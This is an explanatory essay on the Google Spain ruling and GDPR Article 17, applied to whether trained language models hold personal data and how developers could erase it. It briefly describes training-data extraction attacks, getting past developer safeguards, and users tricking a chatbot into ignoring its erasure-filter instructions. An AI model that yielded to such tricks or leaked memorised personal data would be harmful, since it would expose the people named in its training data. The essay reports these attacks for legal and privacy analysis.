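# Google Spain and the right to be forgotten applied to trained language models

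## What did the court decide in Google Spain, and how does Article 17 differ?

On 13 May 2014, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Google Spain SL, Google Inc. v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* that a person can require a search engine to stop showing certain links in response to a search for their name. Lawyers call this remedy delisting. It removes the link from the results for that name, but the page itself stays online. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy statute, has applied since 2018. Article 17 of the GDPR contains a wider right to erasure, under which a person can require an organisation to delete the data itself. People often confuse the two because they call both "the right to be forgotten".

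Privacy scholars, regulators and computer scientists now cite Google Spain and Article 17 in arguments about language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models on huge amounts of web text, much of it about people. Whether someone who appears in that text has a legal right to make a developer remove them is a separate question from whether the developer is technically able to do it.

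In EU data protection law, personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. Both a name in a newspaper notice and a medical file count. Processing covers almost anything one can do with data, from collecting it to destroying it. The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data, and is therefore legally responsible for it.

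### The auction notices

On 19 January and 9 March 1998, La Vanguardia, a daily newspaper with a large circulation in Catalonia, printed notices of a real-estate auction to recover social security debts. The notices named Mario Costeja González as the property's owner. The Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. The newspaper later put the issues online, and a Google search for Costeja's name brought up the two pages.

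The *Opinion of Advocate General Jääskinen* (2013), Niilo Jääskinen's non-binding advice to the judges, describes what Costeja did about it. In November 2009 he complained to the publisher that the debt proceedings had ended many years earlier and were no longer relevant. The publisher refused to erase anything, citing the ministry's order. In February 2010 he asked Google Spain to stop showing the pages under his name, and Google Spain passed the request to Google Inc. in California. On 5 March he filed a complaint against all three companies with the Spanish data protection authority, the AEPD.

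On 30 July 2010, the AEPD rejected the complaint against La Vanguardia, which had a legal justification for publishing. It upheld the complaint against the two Google companies and told them to withdraw the data from the index. The agency considered that a search engine could have this duty even where a statute justified keeping the original page. Google challenged the decision in the Audiencia Nacional, Spain's National High Court, which paused the case and asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR later replaced.

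### From indexing to delisting

Google argued that a search engine does not process personal data, because it handles everything on the web without picking out the personal parts. The Court of Justice disagreed, comparing what a search engine does with the Directive's definition of processing. An engine collects data by crawling the web, retrieves, records and organises them with its indexing programs, stores them on its servers, and discloses them in its lists of results. The definition includes all of these operations. The Court held that they count as processing even though the engine treats other information in the same way, somebody else had already published the data, and the engine leaves them unaltered.

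Google's fallback argument was that it could not be the controller of data it did not know about and had no control over. The court replied that the controller is whoever determines the purposes and means of the processing, and that Google determines both for its own search engine. It also relied on the Directive's aim of protecting people effectively and completely. A search engine adds to what publishers do by bringing a page to users who would not otherwise have found it. Publishers can ask search engines to exclude a page, for instance with a "noindex" code, but an engine remains responsible when they have not done so.

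The Court then qualified the controller's duty. The operator must ensure that its activity complies with the Directive "within the framework of its responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The judgment uses this phrase twice without explaining it. On a natural reading, a search engine operator need not vet the whole web in advance but must act on its own results, which it controls.

Google Inc. ran the search engine from the United States, and Google Spain only sold advertising. The court still held that Spanish law applied to the search service, because the advertising paid for the engine and appeared on the same page as the results.

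Much of the Court's remaining reasoning depends on what happens when a user searches for a person's name. The results give a structured overview of the information about that person on the internet, from which anyone can build a more or less detailed profile. Without the search engine, connecting that information would have been impossible or very difficult. The Court concluded that the link can intrude on private life more than the page does, so a claim against the search engine may succeed even if one against the publisher fails. The publisher may also have a journalistic exemption that the search engine lacks. The person need not go to the publisher first, because pages are easy to copy, sometimes to sites outside the reach of EU law.

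Costeja did not claim that the notices were false. Article 12(b) of the Directive gave people a right to the erasure of data whose processing broke its rules, "in particular" where the data were incomplete or inaccurate. The court read incompleteness and inaccuracy as examples, not as the only grounds for erasure. The Directive also required data to be adequate, relevant, up to date, not excessive for their purpose, and kept no longer than that purpose required. Lawful processing of true data can therefore become unlawful over time, once the data are "inadequate, irrelevant or no longer relevant, or excessive". The person does not have to prove that the link harms them.

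The Court held that the person's rights generally outweigh both the search engine's economic interest and the public's interest in finding the information under that person's name. The exception is when the public has an overriding interest in access, for example because of the person's role in public life. Costeja's notices were sensitive and sixteen years old, and the judges saw no particular reason for the public to find them under his name, but they left the Spanish court to verify this.

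### The Advocate General's dissenting advice

Jääskinen had recommended nearly the opposite. He accepted that Spanish law applied and that indexing is processing. But he argued that a controller must be aware of a defined category of personal data and intend to process them as personal data. The operator of an engine that copies files in a "haphazard, indiscriminate and random manner" fails that test, because it knows only that web pages are statistically likely to contain such data. He warned that, on a literal reading, a law professor who downloads the Court's case-law to a laptop could become a controller of the data in it. He also pointed to the Directive's strict conditions for data on health, religion, politics and sex life. No search engine could meet them for every page it indexes, so treating the operator as a controller would make search engines unlawful. He would have made an exception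 for operators that ignore a publisher's exclusion codes or refuse a site's request to update an old copy in the cache.

The Court's reading fits the wording better. The definition of a controller covers whoever determines the purposes and means of processing, and it contains no test of awareness. Jääskinen's reading would also have given people the least protection against whoever collects the most data least selectively, which fairly describes scraping the web to train a model. His point about sensitive data was stronger, and the Court did not address it until GC and Others v CNIL (2019), where it fell back on the "capabilities" phrase.

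Jääskinen also thought that a right to be forgotten would sacrifice freedom of expression. He argued that someone who searches for a name is using a right to receive information, and that a publisher who leaves a page open to indexing wants people to find it. Disputes over links would involve only the complainant and the search engine, so a private company would be censoring lawful content without the publisher taking part. He predicted that search engines would either remove whatever anyone objected to or face an unmanageable number of requests.

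The Court did little to address these points. It weighed Articles 7 and 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, on private life and data protection, against an "interest" of internet users, and never cited Article 11, on freedom of expression. The barrister Guy Vassall-Adams complained that the Court had in effect required a specific public-interest justification for all published information and had overlooked the inherent value of letting information circulate. A Harvard Law Review comment replied that the judges had read the Directive reasonably and that their critics had not engaged with its privacy values. The narrow remedy also counts in the Court's favour, since La Vanguardia could keep its archive intact and readers can still find the notices by searching for the auction without Costeja's name.

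### What Article 17 adds

Article 17 of the GDPR was drafted before *Google Spain* was decided, which contradicts the common account that the GDPR codified the ruling. A right to erasure had been in Article 12(b) of the Directive since 1995. The European Commission published its draft of the GDPR, with a "right to be forgotten" already in Article 17, in January 2012, a month before the Spanish court referred Costeja's case. In 2013, Jääskinen called the draft an important legal innovation that did not purport to codify existing law.

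In its final form Article 17(1) obliges a controller to erase personal data without undue delay, at the data subject's request, on any one of six grounds:

- the controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or otherwise processed them;
- the person withdraws the consent on which the processing rests, and no other legal ground supports it;
- the person objects under Article 21 and the controller has no overriding legitimate grounds to continue (against direct marketing, the objection alone is enough);
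- the controller has processed the data unlawfully;
- EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data;
- the controller collected the data in connection with an online service offered to a child.

Costeja's argument about the passage of time would now fit under either of two grounds in Article 17: that the data are no longer necessary, or that the person objects to the processing. Objecting has also become easier. Under the Directive, the person had to show compelling legitimate grounds for objecting, whereas Article 21 of the GDPR requires the controller to show compelling grounds for continuing to process the data.

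Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made the data public and must erase them also has to take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to inform other controllers that the person wants links and copies erased. The 2012 draft used "third parties" here, which Jääskinen took as a hint that its drafters did not see search engines as controllers in their own right. The final text uses "controllers", in line with the judgment.

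Under Article 17(3), the right does not apply to the extent that the processing is necessary for freedom of expression and information, for a legal obligation or a public task, for public health, or for legal claims. There is also an exception for archiving in the public interest, research and statistics, but only so far as erasure would make their aims impossible to achieve or seriously impair them. The 2014 judgment did not name freedom of expression, but Article 17(3) makes it an express limit on the right.

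In practice, Article 17 applies more broadly than *Google Spain*, which concerned only search engine operators and the results they show for a person's name. Article 17 applies to any controller within the GDPR's scope and to the data itself. It now also covers delisting. Ireland's Data Protection Commission includes a 2022 delisting complaint, *Delisting request made to internet search engine*, among its case studies on erasure.

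### Two later limits

The first of these rulings concerned where delisting must apply. In 2015, as Search Engine Land reported, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, told Google to apply its delistings worldwide, and Google appealed. In Google v CNIL (2019), the Court of Justice held that EU law requires delisting on the versions of a search engine for all member states, together with measures that prevent or at least seriously discourage users in the EU from reaching the link through a name search. EU law neither requires nor forbids worldwide delisting, so a national authority may still order it after weighing privacy against freedom of information. According to Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, the company delists across its European results and uses location signals to block the link for searches from the requester's country.

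In TU and RE v Google (2022), two managers of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticised their business model and, they said, contained false claims. The Court held that the person requesting delisting must show that the information, or at least a part of it that is not minor, is manifestly inaccurate. They need to provide only the evidence they can reasonably be expected to find, and they do not need a prior judgment against the publisher. The search engine operator has no duty to investigate. If the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious, the operator may refuse, and the person can turn to the regulator or the courts.

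### How often Google delists

Between the end of May 2014 and 16 February 2025, Google received 1,728,375 requests covering 6,809,234 web addresses. Of the addresses on which it reached a decision, it delisted about 3.03 million (51.3%) and left 2.88 million in place. Its reasons for refusing include duplicate requests, technical problems and the public interest in a page, for instance when the page concerns the requester's professional life, a past crime or political office.

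Demand is growing. Google's weekly totals imply about 177,000 requests in 2024. *Polacy chcą usuwać swoje dane z Google. Tylu wniosków jeszcze nie było* (Tokarz, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Google had received nearly 250,000 requests across Europe, covering more than 700,000 web addresses, apparently since the start of the year. In Poland, the share of requests that Google granted rose from just under half to over 60% in September. Most people who use the right are not public figures. According to *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a study of requests to Google, private individuals accounted for 84% of the addresses. Only 1,000 requesters, many of them law firms and reputation managers, accounted for 16%.

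These numbers are evidence against Jääskinen's forecast. Google refuses too many requests for removal to be automatic, and the volume has proved manageable, though Google may be handling requests less carefully as a result. A Milan court has ordered it to overhaul its procedure because its heavily standardised, automated replies fell short of Articles 17 and 21 of the GDPR, according to Telecompaper's *Milan court orders Google to overhaul 'right to be forgotten' process*. No refusal rate would resolve Jääskinen's complaint that publishers have no part in the process.

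### An index and a language model

Delisting is technically easy because a search engine keeps an index. As Jääskinen described it, Google's crawler fetches copies of pages, and its indexing program records each term with a list of the pages on which it occurs. To delist a page, the operator blocks the pairing of a name with the page's address. A language model has no such list, only a very large set of numbers called parameters, which are random at first and are adjusted during training. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model uses its parameters to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The software then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually follows. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, usually with further training afterwards to make the model useful in conversation.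 The result is a file of billions of numbers that works without the training text. Each passage changes many parameters and each parameter is affected by many passages, so there is no entry for Costeja or La Vanguardia that an engineer could look up and delete. To remove what the auction notices contributed, a developer would have to train a new model on text without them or try machine unlearning, a family of methods meant to make a trained model behave as if chosen data had never been in its training set.

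## Does a trained language model contain personal data?

Article 17 obliges a controller to erase personal data, so it applies to a model's parameters only if they contain personal data. If they do not, a person can still ask the developer to delete their data from the training dataset, or ask a chatbot's operator to stop it from making statements about them. If a model does contain personal data, other organisations that download it, host it or pass on a copy are also processing personal data and need a legal basis. European regulators have given conflicting answers on whether models contain personal data.

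### The Hamburg argument

In October 2023, the Danish data protection authority took the view that a model is only the result of processing personal data. It compared a model to a statistical report, which contains conclusions about a group of people but not the underlying data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) set out a similar position in detail in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a non-binding discussion paper.

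HmbBfDI's argument begins with tokens. A typical tokeniser splits the German sentence "Mia Müller hat gelogen." ("Mia Müller has lied.") into "M", "ia", "Mü", "ller", "hat", "gel", "ogen" and a full stop. None of these fragments identifies anyone, and "ogen" also occurs in "personenbezogen", the word for "personal" in the German term for personal data. Training then sets the relationships between tokens. After "Mü", for instance, the model may give "ller" a higher probability than "he", which would complete "Mühe" (effort). HmbBfDI regards this as a pattern in German, not as information about a woman called Mia Müller. It adds that a model differs from an encrypted file because no key can turn the parameters back into the complete training text.

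The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses, exam answers, vehicle identification numbers and the strings that record people's advertising choices as personal data. According to HmbBfDI, all of these point to a particular person or to something that belongs to them, a function it calls "targeted association". It finds no such link in tokens or in the relationships between them.

Researchers have nevertheless made models output passages of their training text, including personal details. HmbBfDI answers that a match can be a coincidence, and that ruling this out requires comparing the output with the training data, which developers rarely publish in full. It also relies on *Breyer* (2016), in which the Court of Justice disregarded ways of identifying a person that the law prohibits or that take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Extraction may fall into both categories, since it requires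 expertise and getting past a developer's safeguards could be an offence under section 202a of the German Criminal Code. One research team put the cost of an attack at $200, but HmbBfDI objects that this covered only the queries, not the labour or checking the outputs against nine terabytes of text.

HmbBfDI concludes that the rights of access, rectification and erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but not to the model. In its view, a company can store a model on its own server without consequences under data protection law. The company can also use the model lawfully even if the developer broke the law in training it, although the developer remains responsible for that breach.

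### Do the premises hold?

Data can be personal even when its smallest units identify nobody. A customer database is made up of letters and other characters, and it is still personal data when a disk stores it as ones and zeros. Nolte, Finck and Meding (2025) make the same point about JPEG, MP3 and PDF files in *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models*. So although Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) is right that single tokens identify nobody, this proves little. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, agrees that encoding makes no difference. In its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it accepts that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

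The Müller example also understates what the parameters do. A model computes the next token from all the text before it, not just from the previous fragment. If a particular street becomes the most probable continuation of "Mia Müller lives at" because the training text contained her address, the parameters encode something about her, as well as the fact that "ller" often follows "Mü" in German.

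Nolte and colleagues reject the comparison with a statistical report because nobody can enter a name into a report and get that person's details back. In a small experiment, they also edited the parameters of GPT-J 6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and changed its completion of "The last name of the president of the USA is" from "Trump" to "Macron". An unrelated answer about the Eiffel Tower stayed the same, and a reworded question about the president still produced "Trump". The experiment shows that parameters can carry a fact about a named person. However, this fact is among the most repeated on the web, so the experiment is weak evidence about private individuals.

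"Targeted association" is legally the weakest premise, because HmbBfDI took a feature that the decided cases had in common and made it a requirement. In *Nowak* (2017), which concerned exam answers, the Court held that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. Any one of these is enough, so a statement about someone's debts relates to them through its content, whether or not anyone designed it to point to them.

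The premise about effort is stronger, because the legal test does depend on how likely identification is in practice. But the EDPB's Opinion notes that users can also obtain personal data from a model by accident. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), published for consultation in July, the Board considers most documented re-identification techniques feasible on ordinary hardware and expects AI agents to make them even cheaper. It accepts that people will generally obey a legal prohibition, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they will not. HmbBfDI itself advises companies that run a model to install filters against extraction, which would hardly be necessary if extraction took prohibitive effort.

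Its point about coincidental matches has some support in the draft. The EDPB gives the example of someone who infers the salary of every employee in a large organisation and is confident of having got one right, but can only guess which. It does not count this as identification. A model that mixes true details with invented ones could put its users in a similar position. But if the true details come up consistently, a user can act on them without seeing the training data.

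### The case for treating models as personal data

In *Algorithms that remember* (2018), Michael Veale, Reuben Binns and Lilian Edwards argued the opposing view. They said a model could itself be personal data if it is open to model inversion, a type of attack that recovers information about people in the training data from the model. They compared such a model to pseudonymised records, which have no names but can be linked back to individuals by someone with additional information. The GDPR generally treats these records as personal data. On this view, a developer who passes on a model without a legal basis has probably caused a data breach if someone inverts it.

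Nolte and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. They argue that a model is itself personal data if anyone is reasonably likely to be able to extract identifiable people's data from it, and that the rights of access, rectification and erasure then extend to its parameters. They cite estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training data word for word, with larger models memorising more and repeated text more likely to be memorised. They suspect that their opponents reject this view because developers would find its consequences unmanageable. Jääskinen also argued from consequences when he warned about search engines in *Google Spain*, and the Court did not follow him.

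### The EDPB's test

The Irish data protection authority asked the EDPB for an opinion in September 2024 because national authorities had no common position. The Board answered that December. It held that nobody can assume that a model trained on personal data is anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant:

- the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about the people in the training data directly from the model;
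- the likelihood that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they intend to.

The test takes account of all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model fails if they are significant for even one person. Models whose purpose is to provide personal data from their training fail automatically. The Board's examples are a model that imitates an individual's voice and one designed to give such data in reply to questions about a specific person. The Board did not discuss whether a general chatbot falls into this group. Developers want their chatbots to answer questions about presidents and footballers, so it is hard to see how a general-purpose model trained on the open web could pass.

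The developer has to supply the evidence. Authorities can look at how it chose and filtered its sources, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. They can also examine how it tested the model against known attacks, though passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. A filter on outputs makes it less likely that a query will produce personal data, but someone who has the parameters can bypass it. If an authority cannot confirm that the developer took effective measures, it can find a breach of the GDPR's accountability principle.

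Some still hold HmbBfDI's position. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the BfDI, held a public consultation from 10 July to 31 August 2025. BfDI (2025) started from the position that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. According to Roccia, in *A view from Brussels*, it also considered that complete anonymisation of models is generally not reliably possible. Two of its staff, Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), presented the results in January 2026 in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. They counted 30 responses, more than half of them from business. One sixth of the respondents thought that language models are always anonymous, one sixth that they never are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment of each case. Public bodies took both extreme positions. One repeated the argument about tokens, while another said it treats language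 models as not anonymous because the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic.

The risk-based majority included Bitkom, the German digital industry association. Its response, *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025), supported the EDPB's focus on the likelihood of re-identification. The civil-society association D64 (2025) complained that developers systematically neglect safeguards such as removing duplicates from the training data. In 37% of the answers, respondents called the risk of extraction real or high, while in 27% they called it low, on the grounds that only public figures' data would come out. To honour people's rights, 76% favoured measures outside the model, such as output filters. These are the opinions of people who chose to respond. The BfDI's staff noted that the "always anonymous" view contradicts the EDPB's Opinion.

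### The same model in different hands

One association told the BfDI that the risk can be minimal when only a limited group inside an organisation can access a model. The Court of Justice has since strengthened this kind of argument. *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned information that the Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, had collected from people and passed to another organisation. The EDPB reads the judgment to mean that the same information can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another, depending on each one's means of identifying the people concerned. This qualifies the comparison with pseudonymised records, because such records are no longer automatically personal data for everyone who holds them.

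The Court also held that the SRB had to tell people about the recipient even if the data were anonymous in the recipient's hands. The duty arose when the SRB collected the data, and at that point they were personal data for the SRB. By the same logic, a developer that receives an erasure request could not defend itself by arguing that its customers cannot identify anyone.

The draft guidelines draw a method from the judgment, which is to establish who holds or could get the data and then assess each holder's means. For a language model, the result depends on the holder. The developer has the parameters and usually the training data, so it can search the data for a name and compare what the model outputs. A company that runs a copy internally has fewer means and might be able to show that the copy is anonymous in its hands, but its means include those of any specialist it could easily hire.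 A cloud provider that runs the model on the developer's behalf has to adopt the developer's perspective. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website never holds the parameters, so only the outputs matter for them.

Publishing the parameters removes most of these distinctions, because anyone can then download and test the model. The relevant people may include investigative journalists, unethical companies and criminals. Under the draft, an organisation holds personal data if it is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the people in them, even if it could not identify anyone itself. A developer that releases a model openly therefore cannot rely on its own inability to extract anything from it.

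### Memorised text, learned facts and correct guesses

A model that fails the EDPB's test may still contain no data about the person who asks for erasure. A chatbot asked about Mario Costeja González might reproduce the wording of the 1998 auction notice, which would be verbatim memorisation. It might state in different words that his property went to auction over social security debts, which would be a learned fact. Or it might state that he speaks Spanish, which is a safe guess from his name. The first two outputs would depend on training text about him, but a model trained on no text about him could produce the third.

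A model's correct guess about a person can be quite detailed. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) cites research in which models inferred traits such as location, gender and income from people's Reddit posts with up to 85% accuracy. The information came from the posts in the prompt, so the parameters need not have held anything about the people who wrote them. The outputs can still be personal data, and so can false statements about a real person. Even HmbBfDI accepts that people have rights over such outputs.

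The draft guidelines distinguish an inference about a person from the general statement behind it. For example, one can infer from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green. The inference is personal data about Connor, but the general statement is not, because it does not depend on his data. In harder cases, the EDPB suggests producing the data again without the person's records and checking whether the inference can still be made. For a language model, this would mean retraining from scratch without the text about that person, which is far too expensive to do for every request.

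Staufer developed a cheaper test, using facts from Wikidata, the structured database that supports Wikipedia. The test inserts a true value and 100 false ones into a sentence such as "Jane Doe's profession is …" and measures how probable the model makes each version. The measure is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is lower for more probable text. Probability alone would favour common professions, so each value $v$ gets a score that corrects for this:

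$$s(h,v)=[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(h,v)]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde h}[\mathrm{NLL}(h_0,v)-\mathrm{NLL}(\tilde h,v)]$$

Here $h$ is the real name, $h_0$ is a generic subject such as "this person", and $\tilde h$ is an altered name such as "Enaj Doe", with the score averaged over several altered names. Staufer sets $\alpha=1$, which cancels the generic terms. The score is then the average NLL with the altered names minus the NLL with the real one, which measures how much more probable the real name makes the sentence. If a true value scores highest, the fact counts as memorised. The test does not distinguish verbatim memorisation from a learned fact.

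Staufer ran the test on 15 open models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Pythia and Qwen3 families, with 410 million to 70 billion parameters. The test used 200 people from Wikidata, half with a high web presence and half with a low one. Staufer judged web presence by the length of each person's Wikipedia articles, their page views and the number of language editions. The test covered each person's occupation, language, place of birth, gender and citizenship, with 11 wordings per fact.

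All the models associated more facts with the well-known people. For Llama 3.1-8B, the rates were 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the other group. These figures use a strict measure that gives higher scores for consistency across wordings. Staufer describes this measure in two incompatible ways, as the share of wordings that succeed and as a count of facts for which every wording succeeds. If one successful wording is enough, the rate for well-known people exceeds 80% for every type of fact. This lenient count may be closer to the legal question, since users can rephrase a prompt as often as they like.

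Model size also mattered. The smallest models associated few facts with anyone. Among the larger ones, the number of facts levelled off, but the true value's lead over the alternatives grew. Mistral-Small-24B did unexpectedly badly for its size, perhaps because its developer had filtered the training data or removed duplicates.

These results weaken the claim that only public figures are at risk, but by less than the percentages suggest. A name often reveals a person's gender and hints at their language and citizenship. The test uses altered names to control for these clues, but scrambling "Jane" into "Enaj" removes much of what marks it as a woman's name, so some of the facts counted as memorised may be correct guesses. The less-known people also all had Wikidata entries, and Staufer leaves people without one to future work. It is still unknown how often a model retains a fact about someone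 who, like Costeja, appears in only a couple of old newspaper notices.

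## Must a developer honour an erasure request, and does delisting show how?

Article 17 has no exemption for AI developers, so a developer that is the controller of someone's personal data must honour a valid erasure request unless one of the exceptions in Article 17(3) applies. What the developer has to do is much less clear when the data may be in a model's parameters. In *Google Spain*, the closest precedent, the Court accepted a remedy that changes only what users see. Whether that remedy suits a language model depends on how closely the model resembles a search engine.

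### What a chatbot shares with a search engine

*Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023, later revised) compares search engines with language models. Both draw on the web. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, made up 60% of the training data for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. People use both to look things up, and companies now combine them. Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, and Google's Gemini can search the web.

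The most important legal similarity is that neither a search company nor a model developer shares the publisher's purpose. A newspaper prints a notice to inform its readers, while a developer copies it to train a model and offer a service. A chatbot may also make scattered information about a person easier to find, which was the Court's main concern about search engines. Zhang and colleagues conclude that organisations that train language models are controllers. The EDPB reaches a similar result in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), which it put out for consultation in July. A developer that decides what to scrape and why is generally the controller, even if a contractor does the scraping. If the developer reuses a dataset that another company scraped for its own purposes, each company is in principle responsible for its own processing.

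A search engine points to existing pages, whereas a language model predicts words and so can make a statement about someone that no page contains. Users may also reveal a great deal about themselves in conversation with a chatbot, but this matters less to someone who has never used one.

Because a language model generates its answers by prediction, people have a harder time finding out what information a company has about them. Costeja only had to type his name into Google. A person who questions a chatbot sees only one of the answers it might produce, and the next may differ. In April 2024, Zhang and colleagues gave ChatGPT identical prompts about a deceased chemistry professor in two separate conversations, and it gave two different answers, both wrong.

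If a publisher takes a page down, the page drops out of search results once the search engine's stored copy expires, but deleting a page from a training dataset affects only models that the developer trains afterwards.

### Delisting is closest to suppression

Delisting removes a page only from the results of searches for a person's name. The page stays in the search engine's index, so an engine that complies with *Google Spain* continues to process the data. The nearest equivalent for a language model is suppression, in which the provider stops the chatbot from mentioning Costeja's debts when someone asks about him but leaves the model's parameters unchanged.

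Google Spain gives developers a respectable argument that EU law can accept a change in a model's outputs. But Costeja asked Google only to stop showing the pages under his name, so the Court did not have to decide what erasing data from a company's own systems would involve. It also made sense to keep the pages findable in other ways, because readers could consult them as a source, which they cannot do with a model's parameters.

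Suppression is also less exact in a chatbot. A search engine blocks one address for one name, whereas a chatbot's filter has to recognise the same fact in any wording or language, preferably without blocking answers about other people with that name. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated a simple version by adding a list of approved erasure requests to ChatGPT's instructions. Before the change, ChatGPT described a meeting between two people involved in a well-known scandal. Afterwards it declined, but cited an approved request to remove information about their relationship, so the user learns that there is something to find. The researchers call such methods "band-aid" approaches and warn that users can trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and that a provider relying on these methods alone may not comply with the law.

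### One request, four places

Suppose that in the 1990s a newspaper printed a notice about the forced sale of Ana's flat to pay a debt. The notice is now online, and a chatbot mentions the debt when someone asks about her. Ana, a private individual, sends an erasure request to the company that trained the model and runs the chatbot.

The company probably relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for training, because the EDPB considers it unrealistic to obtain consent from everyone whose data a scraper collects. Ana can therefore object under Article 21, and the company must stop using her data unless it shows compelling grounds that override her interests. She can also argue that the company no longer needs the data, or that it never had a legal basis. The EDPB gives an example of a text model that would generally have one, but its developer uses only material that people have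 manifestly made public themselves, and takes further safeguards. The company cannot rely on this example because Ana did not publish the notice about her debt, though that does not prove it acted unlawfully.

Erasure is easiest in the stored dataset. The company can search the text for Ana's name and delete the notice, though she may have to supply the web address or other details to show which Ana she is. Freedom of expression is a weak defence for keeping text in a training file that the public cannot read. The research exception is not much stronger, since losing one notice would hardly impair a project that uses trillions of words. Zhang and colleagues add that ChatGPT was commercial even though OpenAI called it a "research preview". The company should also put Ana on an opt-out list, as the EDPB suggests, so that the next scrape does not collect the notice again. If another company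 supplied the dataset, she would have to write to that company as well.

Ana has the same grounds for erasure from the parameters, provided that the model contains data about her. HmbBfDI would end the inquiry here, because it holds that no language model contains personal data. On the EDPB's view, the inquiry continues, and Article 17(3) has no exception for erasure that is difficult or expensive. Article 17(2) mentions available technology and cost, but only for the duty to inform other controllers. Read literally, Article 17 would require the company to retrain the model from scratch on data that excludes the notice, or to use an unlearning method that achieves the same result.

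It would also have to do so "without undue delay", which people commonly take to mean one month, with two more for complex requests. Meta trained the first version of its LLaMA model between December 2022 and February 2023, so a single training run can exceed the normal limit. Zhang and colleagues expect that any new interpretation of the law may have to make trade-offs. The EDPB has not said that every request requires retraining. Its Opinion 28/2024 lists techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training among the measures a company can take beyond its legal duties, but does not explain what the minimum duty is. In practice, the company would probably leave the notice out of its next model and suppress mentions of the debt in the meantime. *Google Spain* offers some support for this, but does not establish that it is enough.

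Each answer about Ana's debt is itself processing, whatever the parameters contain. The balancing in *Google Spain* fits this stage well. Ana has no role in public life and the debt is decades old, so her interests should prevail. If she were the finance minister, the exception for freedom of expression and information might well protect the answer. To comply, the company would filter the debt out of answers about her and test the filter with reworded questions. It would need a record of what to block, so it would still hold some of the data she wants erased. If the company copied delisting strictly, the chatbot could still name her in an answer about auctions in her town, just as a search engine may show the notice for that query, but her objection under Article 21 could cover that answer too.

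Finally, the chatbot may find the notice through a live web search, so even a model trained without the notice could summarise it. The company is then doing much the same as Google, so the 2014 judgment applies almost directly. When a user asks about Ana by name, the chatbot should not use that page. Delisting by Google does not oblige other companies to do the same, so Ana may have to ask each one.

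### Sensitive data that nobody meant to collect

Ana's debt is ordinary personal data. If the notice had revealed an illness or her political opinions, that information would have been special category data, which Article 9 of the GDPR bans companies from processing unless an exception applies. In *GC and Others v CNIL*, the Court of Justice answered Jääskinen's objection that no search engine could obey such a ban.

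According to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-136/17* (2019), four people had asked to have links removed from the results of searches for their names. The links led to a satirical photomontage of a politician, an article identifying a man as a public relations officer of the Church of Scientology, reports of a judicial investigation into another politician, and reports of a man's sentence for sexually assaulting children. The French authority, the CNIL, refused to order Google to delist the links, and France's Council of State referred the dispute to the Court.

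The Court held that the ban applies to search engines, but only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", a phrase from *Google Spain*. An operator is responsible for linking to a page, not for the sensitive data on it, so the ban takes effect when a person makes a request and the operator checks the link. The operator must then delist, unless the link is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information or another exception applies, such as when the person manifestly made the data public. For old reports of criminal proceedings, the Court added that even if the links may stay, the operator must arrange the results to reflect the current legal position, with the pages that report it first. A chatbot could do the same by starting its answer with the current position, such as an acquittal.

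In the draft guidelines, the EDPB extends this reasoning to AI training, but only to special categories of data that a scraper collects incidentally. It does not relax the rules for data such as Ana's debt, or for a developer that collects health data on purpose. The developer must show that four conditions hold:

- its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- it processes special categories of data only incidentally and residually, never intentionally;
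- it is difficult or impossible to tell whether and how far the scraped material includes such data, and so to avoid collecting them;
- the developer takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the spread of the data.

The Board does not specify which similarities count under the first condition, but it is more specific about the fourth. Before scraping, the developer must define precise criteria, apply filters and exclude sites that structurally contain special categories of data. After scraping, it must delete such data from the dataset as soon as it identifies them, including when a person's request plausibly indicates that the data are sensitive. During development, it must make the model resistant to extraction, test it against the latest privacy attacks and add output filters. Once the model is in use, its operator must constantly monitor the outputs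 and block any sensitive data that appear.

These duties are heavier than those in *GC and Others*, where the search engine could wait for a request. The Board has reason to insist on early action because it accepts that after training "personal data cannot be easily deleted from a model". It expects companies to consider unlearning in the longer term. If unlearning algorithms can one day guarantee the deletion of specific data, they may become an alternative to output filters or retraining. For now, a person who complains about sensitive data in a chatbot's answers can expect the company to improve its output filter.

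### Do the duties make sense?

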